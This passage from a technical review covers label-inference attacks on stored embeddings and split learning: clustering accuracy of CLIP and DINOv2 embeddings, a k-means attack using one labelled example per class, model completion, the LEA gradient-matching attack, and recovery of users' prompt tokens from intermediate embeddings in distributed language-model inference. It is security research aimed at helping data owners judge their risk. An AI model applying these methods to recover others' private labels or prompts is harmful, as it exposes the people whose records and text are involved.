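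In the k-means example with six scans, an attacker who used the silhouette score to choose between the k-means clusters and the true classes would wrongly pick the k-means clusters. K-means put the malignant scan at (4, 2) in a cluster with the two benign ones. For that scan, a is 3.16 and b is 6.48, so it scores 0.51, and the average over all six scans is 0.70. Under the true classes, a and b swap for that scan, so it scores −0.51 and the average falls to 0.47.

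Silhouette scores can also rank encoders in the wrong order of accuracy. In *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations*, k-means clusters of ImageNet-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, had a silhouette score of 0.54 with the encoder DINOv2 and 0.34 with the largest CLIP model, but the CLIP clusters were more accurate, at 99.6% compared with 91.8% for DINOv2.

Data with a low silhouette score can still be at risk. On ImageNet-1K, the same CLIP model had a silhouette of only 0.08, but the best assignment of clusters to classes would still have labelled 52.2% of pictures correctly across 1,000 classes. Scores at or below zero are a better sign for the owner. The silhouette was −0.03 for facial expressions, where clustering accuracy was 31.5% with seven classes, and −0.05 for counting objects in a scene, where accuracy was 23.5% with eight classes.

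Silhouette scores are hard to compare if the attacker has processed the vectors in different ways. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) clustered embeddings of bird pictures after compressing them with t-SNE or UMAP. The silhouette score was 0.71 with t-SNE and 0.87 with UMAP, but the ARI was 0.94 with both.

### A stable grouping that missed the fraud

In the fraud study mentioned earlier, the silhouette failed on a realistic task. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* looked for fake user profiles in a DVD recommender system. Of the 2,095 profiles, 273 (13%) were fake. The recommender had turned each profile into a vector of 64 numbers without using labels that showed which were fake.

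The vectors contained information that distinguishes fake profiles from genuine ones, since a method trained on labelled profiles reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. AUROC is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen fake profile as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

The researchers then fitted a two-group model without labels. Different starting points led to practically the same two groups, but the groups barely matched the true labels (an ARI of 0.049). The smaller group held 41% of the profiles, and 20.6% of its members were fake, compared with 7.8% in the larger group. Labeling the smaller group fake and the larger one genuine would be correct for about 63% of profiles, while labeling every profile genuine would be correct for 87%. Used as a score, group membership had an AUROC of about 0.61.

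The silhouette was 0.41 for this grouping and −0.06 for the true one. The fake profiles didn't form a cluster, so a search for compact groups couldn't be expected to find them. Two standard tools for finding outliers did no better, flagging 15.5% and 12.7% of the profiles, none of them fake. The study tested label-free grouping on only one dataset with one type of attack, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

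In another experiment from the same study, the vectors lacked the label information. The fake profiles were near-copies of real users' profiles on the film site MovieLens, and even the methods trained on labels scored close to 0.5. No attacker can recover missing labels from the vectors alone. But labels that are present without forming clusters still put the owner at risk, because an attacker with enough labelled examples can train a classifier head to predict them.

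### Why trained classifiers produce tight clusters

The DVD recommender had never trained on the fraud labels. A classifier trained on the owner's categories is much easier to attack, because training pulls the items of each class together. This continues even after the network classifies every training item correctly, since the loss keeps falling as the probability of the right class approaches 1. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training, and they observed neural collapse during it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that features of neural collapse begin to appear before the terminal phase, so a network can have tight clusters without fully collapsing.

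To measure how far the process has gone, *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) uses the ratio of the variance within classes to the squared distance between their averages. For two classes,

V = (v₁ + v₂) / 2D²

where v₁ and v₂ are the average squared distances of each class's items from their own average. Papyan and colleagues had used a more elaborate measure that takes account of the direction of the scatter. It requires inverting a large matrix, which *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) describes as expensive for large models. The two measures behaved in much the same way in the 2021 experiments.

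A small ratio guarantees a low error rate, whatever the shape of the classes. An item can be nearer to the wrong average only if it lies at least D/2 from its own. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of items that lie this far away is at most v/(D/2)², or 4v/D². The error rate with known averages is therefore at most 4V for two equally common classes, and at most 4(K − 1) times the average ratio over all pairs for K equally common classes. A ratio of 0.01 guarantees an error rate of at most 4% with two classes, but only at most 36% with ten.

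Classes can be easy to separate even when the ratio is large, because the ratio includes scatter in every direction and only scatter towards the other class causes errors. For two spherical Gaussian clusters in 512 dimensions whose means are six standard deviations apart, the ratio is 512/36, or about 14. The bound is useless at that ratio, although the error rate is only 0.13%.

*Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) also describes a weaker form of collapse, in which each item only has to be closer to its own class average than to any other class's average. When this holds for every item, k-means would stop if it reached the true classes, but it may never reach them. The two elongated classes above meet the condition for all but 0.13% of their items, and the best k-means grouping still splits each class in half.

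### New items cluster less tightly than training items

A stolen table may consist mostly of items that the network never trained on, such as patients who came after the model went into use. Training moves the embeddings of training items close to others with the same label, and a large network can do this even for odd or mislabelled items by memorising them. New items have had no such adjustment, so their embeddings lie near their class only as far as the items resemble what the network has learned. Those that the classification head gets wrong lie on the wrong side of its decision boundary.

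*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a common image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 did not show collapse on test images. In several of the paper's settings, more collapse on the training items went with worse performance on new ones. An owner estimating how well an attack would work should therefore measure clustering accuracy on new items, since training items will probably make the attack look too easy. The split learning attack in the next section has a similar gap between training and test items.

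### How well current encoders cluster

Many stored vectors come from general-purpose encoders that never saw the owner's labels. Clustering accuracy on such vectors has improved so much that older figures understate the risk. A 2018 method that trained its own encoder reached 47.8% clustering accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain k-means on embeddings from a pretrained CLIP model now reaches 83.5%.

The following clustering accuracies come from *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations*. They are for k-means on unmodified embeddings, with the correct number of clusters, from single runs:

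| Dataset | Classes | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 (varied objects) | 10 | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 83.5% | 74.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 67.3% | 46.2% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 7 | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet-Dogs (dog breeds) | 15 | 63.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 53.6% | 68.5% |
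| Caltech101 (objects) | 102 | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-1K (varied objects) | 1,000 | 52.2% | 62.1% |

The number of classes explains only part of the variation in accuracy. Both encoders did far better on the 102 classes of Caltech101 than on seven facial expressions. It matters more whether the owner's categories match the differences the encoder picks up most strongly. Pictures of faces may group by age, pose or lighting before expression. Accuracy also depends on the encoder. DINOv2 was much better than CLIP at telling dog breeds apart but much worse on handwritten digits.

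A better clustering method can recover labels more accurately from the same vectors. On CIFAR-10, repeatedly retraining a small classifier on its own predictions raised the accuracy with CLIP from 83.5% to 97.6%. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, trained several clustering heads on the output of a frozen encoder, combined their groupings and trained a final classifier on the result. Their method reached 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.4% on ImageNet.

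Sometimes the embeddings limit accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared 17 methods on the small CLIP encoder. On Places-365, which has 365 kinds of scene, k-means got 30.8% and the best method got 34.5%. The gap was larger on ImageNet-1K, where k-means got 40.6% and the best method that didn't use any text got 53.2%. *CLUBench* (2026) found that k-means on good embeddings often matches or beats specialised methods, so an attacker may not need a more sophisticated one.

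Embeddings from newer encoders can reveal more about class labels. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, replacing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, raised the ARI from 0.83 to 0.94 on birds and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mammals, with the same compression and clustering methods. Vectors already stored don't change, but re-encoding old records with a better model could make them easier to group.

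Public benchmarks probably overstate the risk for unusual private data. *CLUBench* points out that datasets such as ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs overlap with the training data of popular encoders. A hospital's scans or a factory's defect photographs may resemble that training data much less.

For text, the encrypted-search results given earlier show a similar range, from about 75% on four news topics to 32% on 21 medical subjects.

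## One labelled example per class: the split learning attack of 2022

A 2022 attack on split learning uses a single run of k-means to group the vectors and assign a class to each group. It needs one labelled example per class. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) published the journal version as *Similarity-Based Label Inference Attack Against Training and Inference of Split Learning*. The results here come from the 2022 version.

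### What the party without labels sees

Suppose a bank and a lender train a classifier by split learning. The bank runs the first layers, up to an agreed cut, on its customers' account records. The lender runs the remaining layers and sends back the gradients at the cut, but it never sends the bank the labels, which show who failed to repay a loan.

The attacker is in the bank's position. During training it receives a gradient for every record. After training the gradients stop, but the bank still has the activations that its own layers produce. Those activations are embeddings, so an attack on them resembles one that a thief could carry out on a stolen table. The bank also has the records and the first layers, which a thief lacks, but the attack doesn't use them to group the vectors.

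### Starting k-means from known items

The attack has four steps:

1. Collect the gradients or activations, including those of one item per class whose label the attacker knows. Scale gradients to length 1.
2. Use the vectors of the known items as the starting centres for k-means.
3. Run k-means as usual.
4. Give every item in a cluster the label of the known item in that cluster.

Each cluster starts from a labelled example and takes its label, so the attacker doesn't have to choose among the K! ways to assign labels to clusters. Starting this way is also better than starting at random, because every class gets a centre. However, if the centres drift until two labelled examples share a cluster, one of their labels is lost and another cluster has no label.

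A single item is only a rough substitute for its class average. In a round cloud with 512 dimensions, an item typically lies about 23 standard deviations from the average. Lu and Zhou's guarantee for k-means requires each starting centre to lie well within half the distance between the class averages, so it would not cover starting from single items unless the averages were more than 45 standard deviations apart. K-means often recovers anyway, because the first round replaces each starting item with an average over many items, which removes most of the scatter.

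Liu and colleagues suggest that if the classes differ greatly in size, as in anomaly detection, an attacker could match clusters to classes by size, without any labelled examples. This is doubtful for activations, because k-means tends to split a large class in half before it isolates a rare one, as in the earlier example with 990 benign scans and ten malignant ones. The idea is more plausible for gradients, which form much tighter groups.

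### Gradients during training

For a linear head, the gradient described earlier is p − y multiplied by the head's weights, where p lists the network's predicted probabilities for an item, and y has 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Early in training on ten classes, the network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so p − y is about −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others. All items of a class then have nearly the same gradient. The cosine similarity between the p − y lists of two items is about −0.11 if they belong to different classes, compared with 1 if they belong to the same class.

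As the network improves, the gradients of items it classifies confidently shrink towards zero, but their direction still depends on the class. The attack therefore scales each gradient to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so k-means groups the scaled gradients by direction.

With two classes, p − y points in one of two opposite directions, whatever the network predicts. The scaled gradients within each class are therefore nearly identical, differing only because the head's weights change slightly between training steps, so k-means will almost always separate the classes.

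The attack labelled every training item correctly in all six datasets when it used gradients from the last layer. When the network was split just after the first layer, it labelled at least 96.4% of items correctly in four datasets, but only 74.5% in CIFAR-10 and 22.1% in CIFAR-100. Updating the network after every item could also lower the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 75%. Noise from differentially private training reduced the attack's accuracy only when it also ruined the classifier, and deleting up to 90% of the gradient values did not protect the labels.

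Some VFL systems add up the participants' outputs to get the class scores, so the attacker doesn't need clustering. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, read each label from the signs of the gradient, which is negative only for the true class. They got 100% accuracy on six datasets of their own. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* reports label accuracy of over 98% on CIFAR-10 in U-shaped split learning, where the server sees neither inputs nor labels. These results don't apply to an attacker who has only a table of vectors from a finished model.

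### Activations after training

The table compares the accuracy of the attack on last-layer activations with that of the full classifier on new items. The attacker had one labelled example per class throughout. The figures are label accuracies, so any mistakes in naming the clusters lower them.

| Dataset (classes) | Classifier, new items | Attack, training items | Attack, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
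| MNIST, handwritten digits (10) | 98% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing (10) | 90% | 62.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (10) | 79% | 99.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs (100) | 50% | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Dogs vs. Cats (2) | 88% | 99.9% | 87.6% |
| Histopathologic Cancer Detection, tissue images (2) | 81% | 99.7% | 85.0% |

On Dogs vs. Cats, k-means with two labelled pictures did almost as well on new items as the lender's half of the network, which had trained on 20,000 labels. On the tissue images, the attack scored four points higher than the classifier. A border between two clusters can happen to suit new items better than the one the head learned, but the difference may also reflect ordinary variation between runs.

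On four of the datasets, the attack was much more accurate on training items than on new ones. On CIFAR-10 it labelled almost every training picture correctly but only 72.3% of new ones. Most of that drop comes from the network, whose own classification head gets only 79% of new pictures right. The damage from a theft therefore depends on whether the stolen table holds records the network trained on. If it does, a thief with one labelled example per class may recover nearly all the labels, even if the classifier makes many mistakes on new records.

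Memorisation can't explain the low score on Fashion-MNIST, because the attack did no better on training items than on new ones. The embeddings contain enough information for the head to get 90% of new items right, but the classes do not form the compact groups that k-means is designed to find. One likely reason is that shirts, coats and pullovers look alike. If those classes lie close together, k-means can lower the total squared distance by merging two of them and splitting a more varied class.

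A weak classifier limits the attack but can't fully explain its poor result on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to the classifier, which they deliberately kept inaccurate. But the attack did better on CIFAR-10, with a 79% classifier, than on Fashion-MNIST, with a 90% one. On CIFAR-100, it labelled about half as many new pictures correctly as the classifier did. With a hundred classes, k-means has many more borders to misplace, and the attack starts from a hundred single examples.

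These were small networks, and the newer encoders described earlier can leave the owner more exposed.

### Cut depth, training time and dimension

Gradients are most useful early in training, while activations are most useful late. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the results became erratic in later rounds as the gradients shrank. Activations reveal more about the labels as the network learns to separate the classes, so embeddings stolen from a finished model reveal the most.

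The position of the cut also matters more for attacks on activations than for attacks on gradients. Attacks on activations became more accurate as the cut moved towards the output, because later layers separate the classes more clearly. An owner could therefore protect stored activations by storing those from an early layer. This would give much less protection against a participant who sees gradients, and early activations may reveal more about the inputs.

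Compressing the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variation, improved the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the tissue images. Without compression, the attack on training items had done worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on the other datasets with ten or fewer classes, which suggests that scatter in unimportant directions was part of the reason. Compression made no difference to the attack on gradients. A thief can compress stolen embeddings in the same way, because the method needs no labels.

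### Model completion

An attacker with a few labelled examples can also train a replacement for the missing head. Fu and colleagues call this model completion. Their attacker is a participant in VFL who holds half of each item, such as the left half of every picture, and has its own trained encoder. The attacker adds new layers with random weights on top of the encoder and trains the whole network on the labelled examples. It also uses unlabelled items with MixMatch, which trains the network partly on its own predictions.

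Fu and colleagues varied the number of labelled pictures on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained classifier scored 82.8% on this dataset with both halves of each picture. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an untrained encoder.

| Labelled pictures, all ten classes together | Training items | New items | New items, untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 70.8% | 55.4% | 11.7% |
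| 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 16.8% |
| 120 | 84.1% | 63.1% | 18.5% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 63.9% | 32.2% |

With ten labels, the attacker classified slightly more than half of new pictures correctly using the trained encoder, but barely beat chance using an untrained one. Labels beyond the first 40 added almost nothing to accuracy on new pictures, so by then the main limits were the encoder and having only half of each picture.

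The gap between training items and new ones is small on some datasets. On questions from Yahoo Answers, with ten labelled questions for each of ten topics, model completion got 63.4% of training items and 63.7% of new ones right, while the full classifier scored 71.7%. The difference was also about a percentage point or less on advertising data and breast tissue images. An owner therefore can't assume that new records are much safer than the ones the network trained on.

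Fu and colleagues also tested an attacker who scales up the updates to their own encoder during training, so that the joint model relies on it more. On CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs, this raised accuracy on new items from 54.4% to 60.0%. A thief who arrives after training can't do this. A thief also can't use model completion in exactly this form, because training the encoder requires both the encoder and the original inputs.

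A simpler version of model completion leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the new head. Zheng, Chen and colleagues found this version the most accurate in *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss*. The head's only inputs are embeddings, so someone with a stolen table of embeddings and a few labelled rows could train it too.

### When a trained head beats clustering

With one label per class on CIFAR-10, the clustering attack scored 72.3% on new items and model completion scored 52.4%. The comparison is not fair, because the clustering attacker had last-layer embeddings of whole pictures, while the model completion attacker had half of each picture and an encoder further from the output. Zheng and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on the same embeddings, with one to 32 labels per class for the new head. But they scored k-means under the best possible assignment of clusters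 to classes, so it needed no labels to name the clusters correctly.

The two attacks can start from nearly the same point. When the missing head has a single layer, Zheng and colleagues set its initial weights for each class to the average of that class's labelled embeddings. With one label per class, that average is the labelled item's own embedding, which the clustering attack also uses as its initial centre. K-means then moves the centre using all the unlabelled vectors, which a head trained only on the labelled items doesn't use.

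For round classes this gives k-means a large advantage when labels are scarce. Take two equally common Gaussian classes in 512 dimensions with averages six standard deviations apart, where an attacker who knew the averages would mislabel 0.13% of items. If the attacker assigns each item to the nearer average of the labelled examples, the expected error rate is:

| Labelled examples per class | Error rate |
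|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 32 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

K-means that starts from one example per class and uses thousands of unlabelled vectors should get close to 0.13%. Real embeddings are usually easier for the trained head than this example, because most of their variation lies in far fewer than 512 directions.

With enough labels, a trained head beats k-means when the classes have awkward shapes. For the two elongated classes described earlier, the best k-means grouping is right for only half of the items, while the head gets nearly all of them right. Fashion-MNIST appears to be a milder case. K-means with one example per class got 64.5% accuracy, and the owner's head, trained on all 60,000 labels, got 90%. A trained head overtakes clustering somewhere between one label per class and the full 60,000.

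An attacker can use clustering to give provisional labels to the items it places with confidence, then train a head on those labels to learn better boundaries between the classes. An attack on language models combines the two methods in a similar way.

### Tokens as classes in split language models

Organisations that can't run a large language model on their own hardware can split the model with others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that label theft is more serious here than in ordinary classification. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so its training labels are the input text shifted by one place. Anyone who infers the labels has the private text. In the two-part split they describe, the client sends the labels to the server. The three-part or U-shaped split keeps them with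 the client but doubles the traffic.

The text is also at risk when people only use the model. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied systems in which volunteers each run some of the model's layers. Their attacker runs a middle section, receives one embedding for each token of someone else's prompt, and tries to work out which token each embedding represents. This is a classification problem with one class per token in the vocabulary, or 50,257 for GPT-2.

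Each embedding depends on all the tokens up to that point, but the latest one has the most influence. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the embeddings differed greatly at the fourth token ("dog" or "cat") and only slightly at the later ones. In Llama-3.2, embeddings of "the" from many sentences formed one cluster, and those of "and", "one" and "which" formed others.

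The attacker can send its own text through the system and so obtain a labelled example of any token. In the most restricted case that Luo and colleagues considered, it can afford about one example per token, as in the attack of 2022. Simply matching each embedding to the nearest example worked well only in the early layers of GPT-2:

| Layer | Nearest example is the right token | Right token among the ten nearest |
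|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.5% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 44.8% | 59.3% |
| 20 | 28.8% | 43.9% |
| 30 | 11.5% | 21.1% |

Later layers make labels easier to find in an image classifier but harder to find here, because the attacker wants to recover the input tokens and later layers increasingly prepare the network's output. The clusters overlap more and are not round, since a token's position in the sentence stretches them in particular directions.

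The attack therefore uses nearest-example matching only as a first step. It accepts a match when one token is clearly closer than the alternatives, and adds those embeddings to its labelled examples. It then trains a classifier on the enlarged set, accepts only confident predictions, and can repeat this several times. K-means, by contrast, assigns every item to a cluster in every round, so doubtful items affect where the centres move. Finally, the attack fills the remaining gaps with words that fit the sentence. Luo and colleagues recovered more than half of the tokens in most tests.

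The overlap hardly matters when an attacker has many labelled examples. A classifier trained on about 200 examples per token recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer of the recent models tested. At layer 32 of GPT-2, it recovered 98% of tokens in text from Wikipedia, the same source as its training data, although nearest-example matching had almost stopped working by layer 30. The later embeddings still contain enough information to identify the token, but an attacker needs more than distances to single examples to recover it.

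The classifier needs training examples of every class. When Luo and colleagues applied the Wikipedia classifier to questions from another dataset, accuracy fell from 98% to 61% because about a quarter of the tokens had never appeared in its training data. For each missing token, they generated random token sequences ending in that token and collected the resulting embeddings, which brought accuracy back above 90%.

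This result could carry over to a thief who has only a table of token embeddings, provided the embeddings came from a known layer of a model anyone can download. The thief could run their own copy of the model to produce as many labelled examples of each token as needed, without contacting the victim's system.

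## No labelled examples: testing assignments against training gradients

The 2022 attack needs one labelled example per class to name its clusters. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a gradient instead in *LEA* (Label Enumeration Attack). The attacker, a VFL participant, tries the possible assignments of class names to clusters and keeps the one that best explains the first gradient it receives in joint training.

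### The attack step by step

The attacker holds some of the features of every record. It also knows what the joint model is meant to predict and how many classes there are. It then does the following:

1. Cluster the records by its own features, with one cluster per class.
2. Make K! copies of its untrained model, one for each assignment, and label the records in each copy accordingly.
3. Compute the gradient that each copy would produce in its first round of training.
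4. Take part in the first round of joint training as usual, and save the gradient for its own weights.
5. Compare each simulated gradient with the real one by cosine similarity, and keep the copy that matches best.
6. Train that copy on its cluster labels and use it to predict the label of any record.

Every step except step 4 happens on the attacker's own machine, and step 4 is ordinary participation, so the label holder has nothing to detect. Unlike the 2022 attack, which needed a separate gradient for each record, this one needs only the average gradient over a batch.

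Jiang and colleagues tested two forms of VFL. In the first, each party's model outputs a score for every class and the label holder adds up the scores. In the second, the label holder feeds the parties' outputs into trainable top layers that the other parties can't see, so the attacker has to invent top layers for its simulated models. This causes problems discussed below.

### Why the first gradient points to the right names

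For a single-layer model, the gradient for the weights of class c is the average over all records of

(p_c − y_c) x

where x is the record's features, p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 if the record belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. The labels enter only through y_c. If the clusters match the classes perfectly, and the simulated model makes the same predictions as the joint one, the right assignment reproduces the real gradient exactly. The proof in *LEA* treats the two sets of predictions as equal. In practice they are only close, because the joint predictions also depend on the other parties' outputs, which are usually small at the start.

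With two classes, an untrained model gives each a probability of about 0.5, so p − y is about −0.5 for records in a given class and 0.5 for the others. Swapping the class names changes the sign of every term and reverses the gradient. The right names should therefore give a cosine near 1 and the wrong ones a cosine near −1.

Jiang and colleagues compared this test with the more obvious one, which is to train the models fully and compare their weights. These are the cosine similarities for a breast cancer dataset:

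| Form of VFL and model | Trained weights, right names | Trained weights, wrong names | First gradient, right names | First gradient, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added scores, logistic regression | 0.908 | −0.161 | 0.996 | −0.438 |
| Added scores, neural network | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.982 | −0.967 |
| Hidden top layers, logistic regression | 0.705 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.723 |
| Hidden top layers, neural network | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.871 | −0.695 |

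The trained weights give the wrong names in the third row and only weak evidence for the right ones in the fourth. One reason is that a neural network can reach many different solutions from the same data. Another is probably that the lower layers must learn the same distinction whichever name goes with which group, since the top layer can swap the names by changing sign. The first gradient gives a clear answer in all four rows. Using it also takes far less computation, because the attacker can discard all but one copy after a single round.

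### Binary-LEA names two clusters at a time

With ten classes there would be 3,628,800 copies, too many to run for even one round. Binary-LEA instead takes two clusters and tries every pair of names for them, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 possibilities. It keeps the best pair of names, sets those clusters and names aside, and moves on to the next two clusters, which have 8 × 7 = 56 possibilities. The total is 90 + 56 + 30 + 12 + 2 = 190 simulated models. Each pair of clusters gives the attacker a model that recognises two classes and can also output "neither". The attacker combines the five models to label a record.

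Jiang and colleagues give the total for n classes as n(n + 2)(2n − 1)/12, which is exact only when n is even. For five classes the formula gives 26.25, but the real count is 20 + 6 = 26, with the last cluster taking the one remaining name.

They timed both versions on an ordinary desktop computer, using MNIST pictures of three, five or all ten digits:

| Digits | Copies, all assignments | Time | Copies, Binary-LEA | Time |
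|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 15 seconds | 6 | 16 seconds |
| 5 | 120 | 21 minutes | 26 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | about 3 years (estimated) | 190 | 82 minutes |

Binary-LEA never changes a label after assigning it. If it mistakenly labels the first cluster "7", the cluster that actually contains the sevens can't get that label later, so one error causes at least one more.

### A shortcut for the last layer

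For a single-layer model, the attacker doesn't need to simulate any assignments one by one. Jiang and colleagues don't point this out, but it follows from the formula for the gradient. Let g_c be the real gradient for the weights of class c, and let m_c be the average of p_c x over all N records, which the attacker can compute from its own model. Let s_j be the sum of the features of all records in cluster j. If the attacker gives cluster j the name π(j), the simulated gradient for that class is m_π(j) − s_j/N. The squared distance between the real and simulated gradients is then

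Σ_j ‖g_π(j) − m_π(j) + s_j/N‖²

Each term involves one cluster and one name, so choosing the names is an ordinary assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves. For ten classes, this method requires 100 terms and no simulated training. Unlike Binary-LEA, it always finds the best match. The attack uses cosine similarity instead of squared distance, but the two give the same ranking if all the weights start at zero, because every simulated gradient then has the same length.

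Suppose that, for the 300 pictures of cats, dogs and cars, one of the attacker's features is 1 for every cat, 2 for every dog and 6 for every car, and that the attacker clustered the pictures by other, less reliable features. The feature adds up to 900 over all the pictures. With starting weights of zero, every picture gets a probability of 1/3 for each class, so the gradient for the cat weight is (900/3 − 100)/300, or 0.667. The attacker knows the gradient and every number in that expression except the 100, which is the feature's total over the cats, so it can solve for that total. The gradients for dogs and cars, 0.333 and −1, give totals of 200 and 600.

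The attacker can also add up the feature over each cluster. Cluster A, with 90 cats and 15 dogs, has a total of 120. Each cell in this table is the squared difference between a cluster's total and a class's total:

| Cluster (total) | Cat (100) | Dog (200) | Car (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (120) | 400 | 6,400 | 230,400 |
| B (200) | 10,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| C (580) | 230,400 | 144,400 | 400 |

The right names give 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. The next best assignment, which swaps cats and dogs, gives 16,800. The 35 misplaced pictures shift the totals far too little to change the answer. If the model also has a constant for each class, the gradient for that constant shows what share of the records belongs to the class.

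The full gradient of a deeper network doesn't split up like this, because all classes share the weights of the lower layers. The last layer's gradient does split up, with that layer's inputs in place of x. When the label holder only adds up the parties' scores, the attacker has its own last layer and could use the shortcut there.

### Attack accuracy can exceed clustering accuracy

The figures below are averages of five runs on test data. For MNIST, the attacker held 18 × 28 pixels of each 28 × 28 picture. For the other two datasets, the table gives the results with neural networks. The breast cancer results are from the setting where the attacker held 28 of the 30 features.

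| Dataset (classes) | Clustering accuracy | Attack, added scores | Joint model, added scores | Attack, hidden top layers | Joint model, hidden top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (2) | 93.2% | 93.8% | 98.2% | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Credit (2) | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, 3 digits | 93.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, 5 digits | 91.2% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 88.9% | 93.0% |
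| MNIST, 10 digits | 88.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 94.7% |

On all ten digits, the attack labelled 94.0% of the pictures correctly when the label holder added up the scores. Labels read straight off the clusters could be at most 88.7% correct. The attack can exceed that limit because it uses the clusters to train a model, whose predictions can differ from the labels it learned from.

Random label errors interfere least with training. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled examples added for each correct one, and the networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11 of every 101 examples of a digit carry the right label and about 10 carry each wrong one, a difference large enough to learn from given enough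 data.

K-means mislabels whole regions of similar items, so collecting more data from those regions only adds more wrong labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves bounds on the error of a model trained on labels of this kind, which are a fixed function of the input. The bounds require the labels to be right for more than half of each class, and the wrongly labelled items to have many correctly labelled neighbours. They also require the model to give most items the same label as most of their neighbours. Such a model can't reproduce a wrong label without also mislabelling many correctly labelled neighbours, so training pushes it towards the right answer.

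A model that can fit the mistakes with no extra difficulty will copy them. One example is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A classifier that counts words can learn only this rule, whereas a linear classifier trained on sentence embeddings does better than the rule.

Running k-means on a table of embeddings and then training a linear head on them would cause the same problem. The borders between k-means clusters are flat, so the head can reproduce them exactly, including any mistakes. The MNIST attack had a better chance of correcting its labels because it trained an image network, ResNet18, on the pictures.

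The length of training matters too. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small image network trained on labels produced by a simpler one. With plenty of data, the network corrects the simpler network's mistakes early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement. Jiang and colleagues trained their chosen model until it converged, so stopping earlier might have given better results, though an attacker without true labels would have to guess when to stop.

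With hidden top layers, the attack on ten digits scored 82.8%, which is below the clustering accuracy. One possible cause is that the attack misnamed some clusters. Swapping the names of two digits lowers a run's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, so one swap in one of the five runs would lower the average by nearly four. The paper doesn't report how many clusters the attack named correctly, so naming errors and training errors are hard to tell apart.

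### The credit result is close to always guessing "no default"

The credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has 150,000 records and is used to predict who will fail to repay a loan. According to *The Effects of Data Imbalance Under a Federated Learning Approach* (2024), 139,974 records show no default and 10,026 show a default. Always guessing "no default" is therefore right 93.3% of the time.

The attack scored 93.6% and 94.0% with neural networks, at most 0.7 points above that guess. With logistic regression it scored 83.9% and 81.2%, well below the guess. The clustering accuracy of 93.5% is just as uninformative, since an algorithm that put nearly every record into one cluster would score about the same. Unlike these accuracy figures, an ARI or the share of defaulters found would show whether the attack learned anything about who defaults.

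Jiang and colleagues also tested an attacker with only one of the ten credit features, and report a clustering accuracy of 48.7% and an attack accuracy of 50.8%. Clustering accuracy can't fall below 50% with two classes, so they must have matched clusters to classes in some other way to get 48.7%. Whichever matching they used, the clusters must have split the records roughly in half, much as k-means did with the 990 benign scans in the earlier example. With more than two features, the clustering accuracy settled at 93.2%, again about what a constant guess achieves.

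The breast cancer results are more convincing, but the dataset has only 569 records. If the test set was a fifth of them, as is common, each tumour changes the accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Even an attacker with three of the 30 features got a clustering accuracy of 88.4% and an attack accuracy of 91.2%. MNIST is a larger test, but its digits are unusually easy to group. The paper doesn't name the clustering algorithm used for any of these results.

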